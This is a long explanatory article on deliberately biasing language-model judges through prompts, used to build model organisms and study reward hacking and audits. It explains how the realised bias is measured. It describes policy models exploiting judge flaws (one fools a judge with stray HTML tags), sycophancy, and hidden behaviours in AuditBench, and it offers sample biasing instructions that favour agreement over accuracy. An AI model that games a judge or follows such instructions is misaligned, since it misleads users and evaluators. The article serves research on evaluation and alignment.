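# Prompting a language-model judge with biased personas or instructions

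## Language-model judges and why someone would bias one on purpose

A language-model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) prompted to score, rank or classify text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what chatbots write, such as advice, summaries and stories, has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, list three main uses: measuring how well a model performs, improving a model during training, and labelling or generating data.

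A judge's verdicts depend on its prompt, so whoever writes the prompt can try to make the judge worse on purpose. This can take just one sentence, such as "prefer answers that agree with the user". A flawed judge can be useful to researchers because a model trained on its scores may pick up the flaw, and they can use a model with a known flaw to check whether tests of alignment work (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want). However, judges follow such instructions unevenly.

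### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's input usually opens with a system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules. Then come the rubric (the written criteria for scoring), the question, and one or more answers to it. Some set-ups add a reference answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe rubrics ranging from a few graded dimensions to long lists of yes-or-no items.

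A language-model judge gives a single answer an absolute score or label, according to the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026). It picks the better of two answers and ranks three or more. It can also write a rationale for its verdict.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models grade a university exam in computer vision. Each prompt was about 22,000 characters long and contained the question, its rubric, a reference solution, the student's code, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the items to score. The model returned a score, any bonus marks and a rationale. A short preamble told the model what kind of grader to be. The default was "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." A harsher version began "You are a HARSH teaching assistant" and continued for two more sentences, roughly 200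 characters in total, or about one percent of the prompt. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

J(x, y | I) is the verdict that a judge J gives on answer y to question x under instruction I. The instruction covers everything that stays fixed from item to item (system prompt, rubric and output format). When the judge compares two answers, J takes both. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the similar notation J(x, y, R), where R is the rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, write a verdict as f(x | s), where s is the definition of "safe" in the prompt.

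I₀ is the neutral prompt, and I₁ is the same prompt with a biasing instruction added. That instruction states the intended bias. The realised bias is the difference between J(x, y | I₁) and J(x, y | I₀) across many questions and answers, which researchers can summarise in several ways.

In a hypothetical case, a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and wants help opening an essay with that fact. Answer A writes the opening as requested. Answer B points out that the claim is false and offers a different opening. Under the neutral prompt, a judge might give A 3 out of 10 and B 8. Adding the instruction "Prefer answers that support what the user says" would raise A's score above B's if it worked fully. If it worked only partly, the scores might move to 5 for A and 7 for B, so the judge would be biased but still prefer B.

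### From verdicts to a trained model

The model in training is the policy model, and the half-working case shows why it matters how the judge's verdicts reach it.

One way a judge's bias can reach the policy model is through preference pairs. For each question, the judge picks the better of two answers, which produces a dataset of chosen and rejected answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then trains the policy model to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The dataset records which answer won but not the scores, so the biasing instruction affects training only through pairs where it changed the winner. If it shifts the scores from 5 and 7 to 3 and 8, for example, the pair stays the same.

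In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy model writes several answers to the same question (64 in that work), a scoring model rates each one, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. A judge that takes two marks off every answer therefore changes nothing. But a slight preference for agreeable answers can matter a good deal, because they then score higher than other answers of otherwise equal quality.

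In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used this second route. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps on about 31,000 prompts, using a judge's score under a chosen rubric as the reward.

When a judge is deliberately biased, the clean reward is its score without the injected bias, and the proxy reward is its score with the bias. Training maximises the proxy reward. If the proxy reward keeps climbing while the clean reward stalls or falls, the policy model is exploiting the bias without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. In ordinary training the clean reward isn't available, so nobody can see the two rewards diverge. Wang, Hao and colleagues give this as a main reason for injecting a known bias. Their other reasons are that a real judge has many biases tangled together and that nobody knows at which step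 the hacking began.

### Why a test of alignment needs a flaw known in advance

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is fine or the audit is weak. To find out which, auditors can run the same audit on a model with a known flaw.

A model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by a group at the AI company Anthropic, argued for building them. One stated aim was to learn which techniques catch or reduce deception in a model that researchers know is deceptive. The speaker in a talk on the company's work, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared the practice to mouse studies, in which scientists create an example of a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

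An audit's success rate can be measured only if the model's flaws are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as undue deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one of the ten guesses was correct in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which has a helper model write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised that to 58.0%.

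Model organisms can test training methods as well as audits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses them to test whether a training procedure amplifies or suppresses a flaw. The training data for one organism contains only conversations in which the user offers a correct answer and the model confirms it. In the test, the user offers a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6).

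That organism learns from examples, as do many others. The AuditBench models learned either from chats that display the behaviour or from documents that describe it. With a biased judge, the policy model produces its own answers, the judge scores the flawed ones higher, and training reinforces them, so nobody has to write the flawed answers. This is arguably closer to how a flaw would arise by accident, through a grader with an unnoticed weakness.

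The training method also affects what the finished model organism is good for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some training recipes damage a model's general conversation and reasoning style. This damage goes along with changes in how well tools that read the model's internal activity recover the flaw. In their medical test cases, DPO on preference pairs kept the organism closer to the original model than training it to imitate target answers did. They did not use a biased judge, so the result only indirectly supports training on preference pairs from such a judge.

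A standing objection to all such work is that a deliberately built flaw may not resemble one that arises on its own. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* partly concedes this by placing model organisms on a scale of realism, where those at the low end show only that a behaviour is possible. A model organism trained with a biased judge probably belongs somewhere in the middle, since the researchers chose the incentive but let training determine the behaviour.

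### What a biasing instruction can ask for

There are roughly five kinds of biasing instructions. The invented examples below could all go into the prompt of the judge that scores the Great Wall answers.

- Favour a property: "Give higher scores to answers that agree with the user."
- Change severity: "Award the lowest score you can defend."
- Overlook a type of error: "Do not deduct marks for mistakes about geography or distance."
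- Adopt a persona or belief: "You are a retired teacher who is certain that the Wall is visible from the Moon."
- Redefine a category: "For this task, 'accurate' means consistent with what the user already thinks."

Favouring a property is the most direct of these, because judges already weigh properties of answers. *RewardAnything* (2025) formalises a scoring model that takes a question, candidate answers and any principle in plain language. The principle does not have to be a good one. The bias can also be in the rubric, where it is harder to spot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to bias a judge towards flattery, among them supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a rubric for each. Although the request did not mention flattery, the supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony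 rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

Changing how harshly a judge scores matters most when the absolute score counts, as it does for a student's mark. In training, extra harshness matters only if it affects some answers more than others. An instruction to overlook an error should not change the scores of answers without that error, so a test using only such answers would show no effect.

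Personas and beliefs are the least direct method, because the prompt describes who the judge is supposed to be but not how that should affect its scoring. The retired teacher above should presumably mark answer B down, but that isn't in the instruction. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers put either true or false general beliefs about a topic into the judges' system prompts, then had them evaluate debates on it.

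Changing the definitions a judge uses departs most from how it would normally evaluate content. Alloula and colleagues gave safety judges unusual definitions, such as a rule that sexual content does not count as unsafe.

In practice, a single prompt can combine these kinds. The harsh preamble from the computer vision exam starts with a persona, followed by an instruction to lower all marks and a ban on partial credit for code that does not run.

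### Biases that nobody wrote into the prompt

A language-model judge is biased even under a neutral prompt, because its training gives it priors, which are tendencies toward certain verdicts that nothing in the prompt asks for. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of these built-in biases. Averaged over the tests, the median judge among the 2026 language models changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce. GPT-4o, from 2024, changed 8.7, so the problem persists in newer models. Judges also differ in how harshly they score. In the essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores tracked human scores equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

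This is why any experiment needs the neutral prompt. A judge that prefers agreeable answers under I₁ may already have had some of that preference under I₀, and only the difference is due to the instruction. The judge's existing biases still affect training, though, because the policy model trains on the whole score. An organism meant to have one flaw may end up with others that nobody recorded.

Researchers can also degrade a judge without changing its instructions, by training it on corrupted labels or using a weaker model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, a policy model learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with stray brackets and HTML tags. Alternatively, researchers can hide information from the judge, such as the reference answer, so that it cannot catch certain mistakes.

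It is hard to predict which flaw will result from using a weak judge. A biasing instruction specifies the flaw in plain words, is easy to write, and can be removed by deleting a line, so the same judge can serve as its own control. But the strength of the bias isn't known in advance. It has to be measured from the judge's verdicts, and it may be zero. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the bias out of the main judge's prompt. A second judge checks each answer for a feature such as self-praise, and answers that have it receive a fixed bonus, which the researchers set at half a point in the main experiments.

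A judge may well not have the flaw its prompt was written to give it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and Alloula and colleagues found that the 13 judges they tested were broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when a stated definition departed from their priors. If the judge lacks the intended flaw, an auditor who fails to find that flaw in the trained model may not have missed anything.

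## What the prompt records and how the actual bias is measured

A biasing instruction documents the intended bias, but only measurement can reveal the realised one.

### Why a prompt makes a good record

When researchers make a judge worse through its prompt, the flaw is written out as a sentence that they can keep under version control and compare line by line with other versions. If they train the judge on corrupted labels instead, the flaw ends up somewhere in billions of numerical weights, and finding out what it is takes experiments. Placing the default preamble from the computer vision exam next to the harsh one shows the whole manipulation. Researchers can rerun the judge with the same words, or delete the sentence to restore the neutral prompt. The judge needs no training, so trying ten wordings takes about as much computation as scoring the answers ten times.

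*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) makes a similar case about prompts used in government. It argues that standard documentation covers models and datasets but omits the prompts that staff use, and it proposes keeping those prompts as plain text, with version identifiers and a change log that others can audit.

*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) counted 27 tools that keep a prompt's history, but found no support for working out which part of a change caused a particular behaviour. This gap matters for biasing instructions when one edit adds both a persona and a ban on partial credit. A line-by-line comparison shows both additions, but only separate runs can show which one changed the scores.

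### What the wording leaves open

The instruction "Prefer answers that agree with the user" doesn't specify how many points agreement is worth, and the same words can have very different effects on different judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, then swapped a strict safety policy for a lenient one that covered the same risks. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32%.

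The instruction also doesn't specify whether agreement should count when the user has a fact wrong or when the question is about arithmetic. A judge may apply it to some kinds of question and ignore it on others, much as the safety judges described earlier mostly kept their verdicts when a new definition of "safe" conflicted with their training.

The rest of the prompt can also affect the judge's verdicts. If the rubric takes off three points for factual errors, it conflicts with the biasing instruction on the Great Wall answers, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority. Layout can matter too. Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a safety policy to a separate section at the top, after three annotators had agreed that this didn't change the meaning. In the worst case, the move flipped 9.1% of verdicts beyond what simple reruns would flip. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive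 of the four main judges to harmless rewording under the first policy, but the most sensitive under a second. A biasing instruction that works in one rubric therefore needs to be tested again in another.

Writing the prompt more clearly may not solve these problems. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a similar fix by having a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. For medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance. So if several judges apply a biasing instruction in the same way, that is weak evidence that they apply it as its author meant.

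### The same prompt on a different model

The prompt's largest omission is the model itself. The best evidence on this comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit of August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges, all given the same rubric prompt, each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

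The judges looked alike on the usual measure, correlation with human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, which is the 219-point gap mentioned earlier. Correlation does not measure this gap, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score would leave the correlation unchanged. The audit also covered English essays scored by two trained people, whose average severity differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' severity varied by 15% to 33% of it.

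Severity also changed between versions of the same product line. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and all five shifted by more than chance would explain. Scores fell by 133 points, or 13% of the scale, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and rose by 125 points from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. One judge became unavailable halfway through the study when its provider restricted access.

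The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't document their raters, so the gaps between judges are more reliable than any judge's distance from a human standard. Rewording the Portuguese rubric didn't change the order of the judges from harsh to lenient, but rewording the English one did. Because the models ran on a hosted service, the audit can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software around them. This matters little for record-keeping, since anyone who repeats the experiment gets both.

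The record should include the exact model version, and both prompts should run on the same version at about the same time. If researchers ran the neutral prompt on Sonnet 4.5 in spring and the biased prompt on Sonnet 4.6 in autumn, scores could drop by 133 points even if the biasing instruction did nothing. Rescoring a fixed set of essays at intervals helps catch unannounced changes to the model. In the audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version shifts, but the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100.

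### What to write down besides the prompt

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such records, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge.

The most relevant card here is the one for the final set-up, where users record the model's family, version and size, the date of access, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They also include the full final prompts and the rule that turns the model's output into a score. The trial-phase card covers which other models and prompts they tested and whether they reported the results. This matters for a biased judge because a researcher who tried 30 wordings and kept the one with the strongest effect will probably see a weaker effect on new data. On the evaluation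 card, users state how they checked the judge, what baseline they used, and whether they report results without averaging them together.

The cards are meant for people who want an accurate judge, but they are fairly easy to adapt for a deliberately biased one. The intended bias can go under the question about desirable behaviour, and the neutral prompt under baselines. The cards are based on a literature review, and their designers do not report testing whether filling them in improves evaluations. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineering, gives a similar list, based on discussions with participants, and adds data sensitivity and privacy constraints for sensitive or high-impact tasks. Weng and colleagues propose a shorter "Judge Card" that also records the number of reruns and the rule for extracting verdicts from the model's text.

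### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest measure of realised bias is the flip rate, the share of inputs on which the verdict changes when the prompt does:

Flip rate = (number of inputs x where J(x | I₁) ≠ J(x | I₀)) ÷ (number of inputs)

For a judge that picks winners, this is also the measure closest to what DPO training receives.

However, some verdicts flip without any change to the prompt. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts and then repeated the identical comparison. Between the runs, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between win, tie and loss, even though the temperature was zero, which should make the model choose its most likely next word every time. When new criteria put accuracy first, 26.9% changed. Subtracting the average rerun rate of the two set-ups leaves an effect of 6.7 percentage points. The overall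 score moved by only half a point out of 100 because flips in opposite directions cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the new criteria did almost nothing.

The quantity to report is therefore the excess flip rate:

Excess flip rate = flip rate between prompts − flip rate between identical reruns

If the rerun flip rate isn't subtracted, a judge can look much more sensitive to rewording than it is. In Weng and colleagues' tests, harmless rewording flipped 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, which would have made it look like the least stable judge. But reruns alone flipped 6.8%, so the excess from rewording was about 1%.

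There is no standard rerun flip rate to subtract. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured rates from 0.13% to about 10% across four judges at temperature zero, and recommends at least five reruns per judge. The rate also depends on the prompt. Yorke found that 18% to 21% of outcomes changed on a rerun when GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, but only 2% to 7% when it gave the verdict alone. The neutral and biased prompts each need reruns, since the biasing instruction might change the judge's consistency.

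A flip rate also doesn't show which way verdicts changed, so Weng and colleagues add a directional ratio, the share of flips that go the expected way. When they relaxed the safety policy, 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, and at least 99% of the flips went from unsafe to safe for every judge. Meaningless rewording rarely flipped more than 10% beyond the rerun rate. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to such rewording as to real changes in policy.

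### Flips that the instruction requires

A low flip rate can mean that the judge didn't follow the instruction, or that its choices mostly matched the instruction already. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and picks the agreeing answer in 70 of them under the neutral prompt. An instruction to favour agreement can then flip only the other 30. If 15 of those flip, the flip rate is 15%, but the judge has followed the instruction in half of the pairs where its choice needed to change. Dividing the observed flips by the flips required for full compliance distinguishes between the two explanations.

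In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench collection and had a language model reverse the meaning of a pass-or-fail criterion for each. The answers stayed the same, so every verdict should have flipped. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when the answers came from the model Gemma and in 32.2% when they came from Llama.

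A second test by the same researchers suggests that the judge may be bad at applying criteria of any kind, rather than resistant to instructions. They kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict should again have flipped every time, but it did so in only 37.7% of cases. Some of the reversed criteria and answers may also have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, so its results are weak evidence of how a current large model would do. Still, other researchers should pair the tests this way, to check that a judge can follow a neutral instruction before concluding that it resists a biasing one.

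### Signed error and the paired effect

Where trustworthy human verdicts exist, the judge's signed error is its average score or acceptance rate minus the human figure. A positive value means the judge is too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) used this measure to study the example verdicts that people often include in a judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, its acceptance rate almost exactly matched the human one, an asymmetry that could not have been predicted from the prompts alone.

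The same experiment shows a weakness of signed error, which can be near zero even when the judge makes many mistakes, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. In one rejection-skewed condition, the judge wrongly accepted 33 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 30. The signed error was just 1.5 points, although the judge disagreed with the humans on nearly a third of the answers.

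Signed error also combines the effect of the instruction with the judge's other errors. One way to avoid this is to use pairs of answers that deserve a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) takes the share of these pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the property suspected of biasing it, such as greater length, and subtracts the share in which it prefers the other answer. An unbiased judge would score zero, but the score also includes any preference the judge already had under the neutral prompt.

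The paired effect subtracts that earlier preference. For a question x, let y₁ be an answer with the favoured property and y₀ an answer without it. Then

D(x) = [J(x, y₁ | I₁) − J(x, y₀ | I₁)] − [J(x, y₁ | I₀) − J(x, y₀ | I₀)]

The first bracket is y₁'s lead over y₀ under the biasing instruction, and the second is its lead without that instruction. In the Great Wall example, y₁ is answer A, which goes along with the user, and y₀ is answer B, which corrects the error. The table continues that example with invented scores out of 10.

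| Situation | A | B | A minus B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 3 | 8 | −5 | – |
| Instruction works partly | 5 | 7 | −2 | 3 |
| Instruction works fully | 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge only becomes harsher | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0 |

In the second row, the judge still prefers B, so the flip rate shows no change, while D shows a shift of three points. In the last row, the change in severity affects both answers equally, so it does not affect D.

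Economists call this kind of calculation a difference-in-differences. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how biased messages from users affect a model's decisions. The baseline is the model's response to a neutral message in the same scenario.

Leaving out the second bracket can invalidate a measurement. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges favour answers from their own model family. A common statistic for this correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, so it mostly measured quality. When they compared different judges on answers from the same family, the remaining favouritism was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

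D understates the bias if y₁ already scores 10 out of 10 under the neutral prompt, because the score can't rise. If the agreeing answers in a test set also happen to be longer, an instruction that makes the judge reward length more will look like one that makes it reward agreement more, so ideally the two answers differ only in the favoured property.

### Why one average is not enough

In another invented example, researchers test an instruction to favour agreement on 50 opinion questions and 50 factual ones. D averages 1.8 points on the opinion questions and 0.2 on the factual ones. The overall mean is 1.0, which describes neither group. That mean depends on the mix of questions as well as on the judge, so a test set with 80% factual questions would give 0.52.

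A policy model trained on that judge would have a strong incentive to agree about opinions and hardly any to agree about facts. An auditor who had only the mean might test the finished model with false factual claims, find little agreement, and wrongly blame the test.

Real judges vary in this way. When Yorke added a sentence describing the task as coding assistance, the outcomes that changed beyond the rerun rate were concentrated among the mathematics prompts, for which the sentence was wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of four English essay sets, showed no such pattern in a third, and were harsher on weak essays in the fourth. A report on a biased judge should therefore give D for each type of input, along with the spread across inputs.

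Part of any observed spread is noise, though. If each of the four scores combined in D(x) has independent run-to-run noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in D(x) has a standard deviation of 2σ. Averaging R reruns reduces this to 2σ/√R.

In the invented example, the real standard deviation of D across questions is 0.8 if D is the same for all questions of one type. If σ is half a point, a single run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is larger than the spread researchers want to measure. Averaging five runs reduces the noise to about 0.45. Researchers can then estimate the real variance by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. Over 50 questions, noise from a single run would typically move a group average by only about 0.14, so one run per question would be enough to detect the gap between 1.8 and 0.2.

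Verdicts are noisiest when the answers are close. When Yorke reran the unchanged set-up, 43.4% of outcomes changed among prompts that had been exact ties, against about 5% where the judge had shown a clear preference. Changing the criteria also mostly flipped close calls. A test set full of evenly matched answers will therefore show a higher flip rate than one with obvious winners, even if the instruction shifts the scores by the same amount in both. Averaging over reruns reduces noise but doesn't correct the judge's priors. In the essay audit, it made scores more stable but no more accurate.

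### Reading a bias off a judge's rankings

All of these measures require researchers to know which property to look for. Another method uses the judge's rankings to estimate how much weight the judge gives to many properties at once. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) used this method to examine judges working under Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

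They first had a language model break the constitution down into 329 separately scored behaviours, and kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three models served as judges: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each judge scored a pool of candidate answers on all 89 behaviours. Separately, it ranked the pool with the full constitution in its prompt, picking the best answer, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all.

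The judge scored sycophancy by comparing two answers, one to the original request and one to the same request without any hint of what the user hoped to hear. The first answer counted as sycophantic if its substance was closer to what the user wanted. Warm praise alone didn't count, since the work might deserve it.

The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained the rankings. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores:

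r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + β₂φ₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y)

Here φₖ is the answer's score on behaviour k, and βₖ is the weight on that behaviour. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, the probability that the judge picks answer y next is exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers still in the pool. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable. For example, if the weight on sycophancy were 0.3 and two answers differed only by two points of sycophancy, the judge would pick the more sycophantic one about 65% of the time.

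Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive. With the other 88 scores held equal, Gemma tended to rank more sycophantic answers higher, despite instructions in its prompt not to. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the prompt matched the direction of the measured bias for one of the three judges.

How much this result shows depends on the fit. The weight on sycophancy is estimated after accounting for the other behaviours on the list, so it could change if the list included different ones, especially overlapping ones such as overly soft feedback. The same model did both the scoring and the ranking, so poor recognition of sycophancy would distort both. A behaviour missing from the list can't get its own weight, but it may affect the weight of a behaviour it tends to accompany. The fit also uses a single weight for sycophancy across poems, mathematical solutions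 and everything else in the data, so it has the same problem as the averages.

The positive weight also doesn't measure the constitution's effect, because all the rankings came from prompts that contained it. Gemma might have been even more sycophantic without it. To measure the effect of a biasing instruction this way, researchers would have to collect rankings under both I₀ and I₁, fit the weights separately to each set, and compare them. But an instruction that makes the judge's choices more erratic would shrink all 89 weights together, so a smaller weight on sycophancy wouldn't be evidence of a less sycophantic judge. It would be safer to compare the weight's size relative to the other weights under each prompt.

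## Telling a judge to favour a property such as agreement or length

A judge told to "give higher scores to answers that agree with the user" still applies its rubric and the preferences it acquired in training. The verdict depends on how heavily it weighs agreement against these other considerations. In the Great Wall example, a three-point shift towards agreement was not enough to put answer A ahead of B. The same shift would change the winner on a question where the answer correcting the user led by only two points.

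### Saying which consideration comes first

The instruction "Prefer answers that agree with the user" could mean that agreement breaks ties between equally accurate answers, that it counts as much as accuracy, or that it overrides accuracy. On the Great Wall question, B wins under the first reading and A wins under the last. An author who wants A to win should add "even if they are less accurate", because a judge trained to favour accurate answers will probably apply a milder reading if the prompt allows one.

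*RewardAnything* tested instructions that told its judge how to weigh length against accuracy. The test used the "hard" pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark, in which a correct but brief answer is paired with a wrong but detailed one. The judge received five versions of the principle, ranging from length alone, through equal weight, to accuracy alone. It picked the correct answer in 82.5% of pairs with accuracy alone, and in 81.6% when length mattered only between equally correct answers. It did so notably less often when length and accuracy had equal weight.

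The version at the other end, "I want only long responses; accuracy and other factors should be completely ignored", is in effect a biasing instruction. A judge that obeyed it fully would score close to zero on these pairs, because the longer answer is the wrong one. The researchers' analysis focuses on the equal and accuracy-first versions, which favour something judges already learn to value, so success with those versions is little evidence that judges would follow an instruction to put length ahead of accuracy.

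Giving a judge a clear priority does not remove its existing biases. In the main RM-Bench comparison, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to put factual correctness above length and presentation. It chose correctly in 85.7% of easy pairs, where the correct answer is also the more elaborate one, but in only 69.5% of hard pairs.

The researchers also varied how clearly the principle was written. Listing two goals ("accurate and detailed") sometimes worked worse than the nearly empty principle "Good responses are preferred". The best version ranked the goals and addressed the difficult case by stating that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one. A biasing instruction could use the same structure by telling the judge to rank answers by how far they agree with the user, use accuracy only to break ties, and place an incorrect answer that agrees above a correct one that doesn't.

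Priority wording may also have little effect, as when Yorke gave GPT-4.1 accuracy-first criteria. All the prompts were about coding or mathematics, where the default criteria already included looking for errors, so there was probably little left to change. The new criteria also dropped an instruction to write a reference answer first, so some of the small effect may not come from the priority wording.

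### RABench, the early systematic test

*RewardAnything*, released in June 2025, also introduced RABench, a benchmark for whether judges follow stated preferences. The benchmark uses 50 of the 200 principles written for the paper, which cover content, structure, tone, logic and style. Its questions come from an existing collection covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Ten language models answered each question with a principle to follow, and they followed it with varying success.

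GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 supplied the labels by scoring the answers from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principle and ranking them. An algorithm then looked for the longest ordering in which each pairwise preference had the support of at least three of the four models. Two people checked each resulting ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both considered valid. The two agreed 89% of the time, or 0.57 after correcting for chance. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of answers.

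The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge put in the same order as the labels. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Chat | Code | Safety | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.6 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 84.3 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0 | 63.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
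| Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 66.6 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 65.3 | 61.9 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 64.3 |

GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in every domain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost 20 points worse on code than on safety. A researcher who tested a biasing instruction only on safety questions could therefore overestimate how well Gemini would follow it in other domains.

RewardAnything-8B is Qwen3-8B trained further to follow principles, which raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 81.9%. The judge was trained with GRPO and rewarded for rankings close to the labels. Swapping a very good answer with a very bad one reduced the reward more than swapping two similar answers. The roughly 4,000 training examples used 150 principles, none of which are in the benchmark.

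The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Training the judge to imitate the labelled evaluations directly, without reinforcement learning, gave 62.3% accuracy, which is worse than no extra training. Training on pairs instead of whole rankings gave 73.2%. When the finished judge had to score without reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 73.9%. Such training could make a small model follow a biased judge's instructions more closely while leaving the bias in the prompt, where others can still read it.

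### Why a high score may not mean obedience

Three of the judges in the table also supplied labels, so each was scored partly against its own labels. This overlap makes GPT-4.1's 82.5% hard to interpret, though Gemini's result shows that it doesn't guarantee a high score. The gain from training is also hard to interpret, because the training examples were labelled by the same method, without the human check. RewardAnything-8B may partly have learned to rank answers as the four models that supplied labels do.

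A second limit, more important for biased judges, is that most of the principles are virtues, such as clear organisation, coherent reasoning or an encouraging tone. An answer with the stated virtue is often better in other ways too, so a judge can ignore the principle and still rank it first. In one ablation, the researchers removed the principles from both training and judging, and the judge still matched the labels on 67.4% of pairs. GPT-4.1's score looks less impressive compared with that figure than with the 50% expected by chance.

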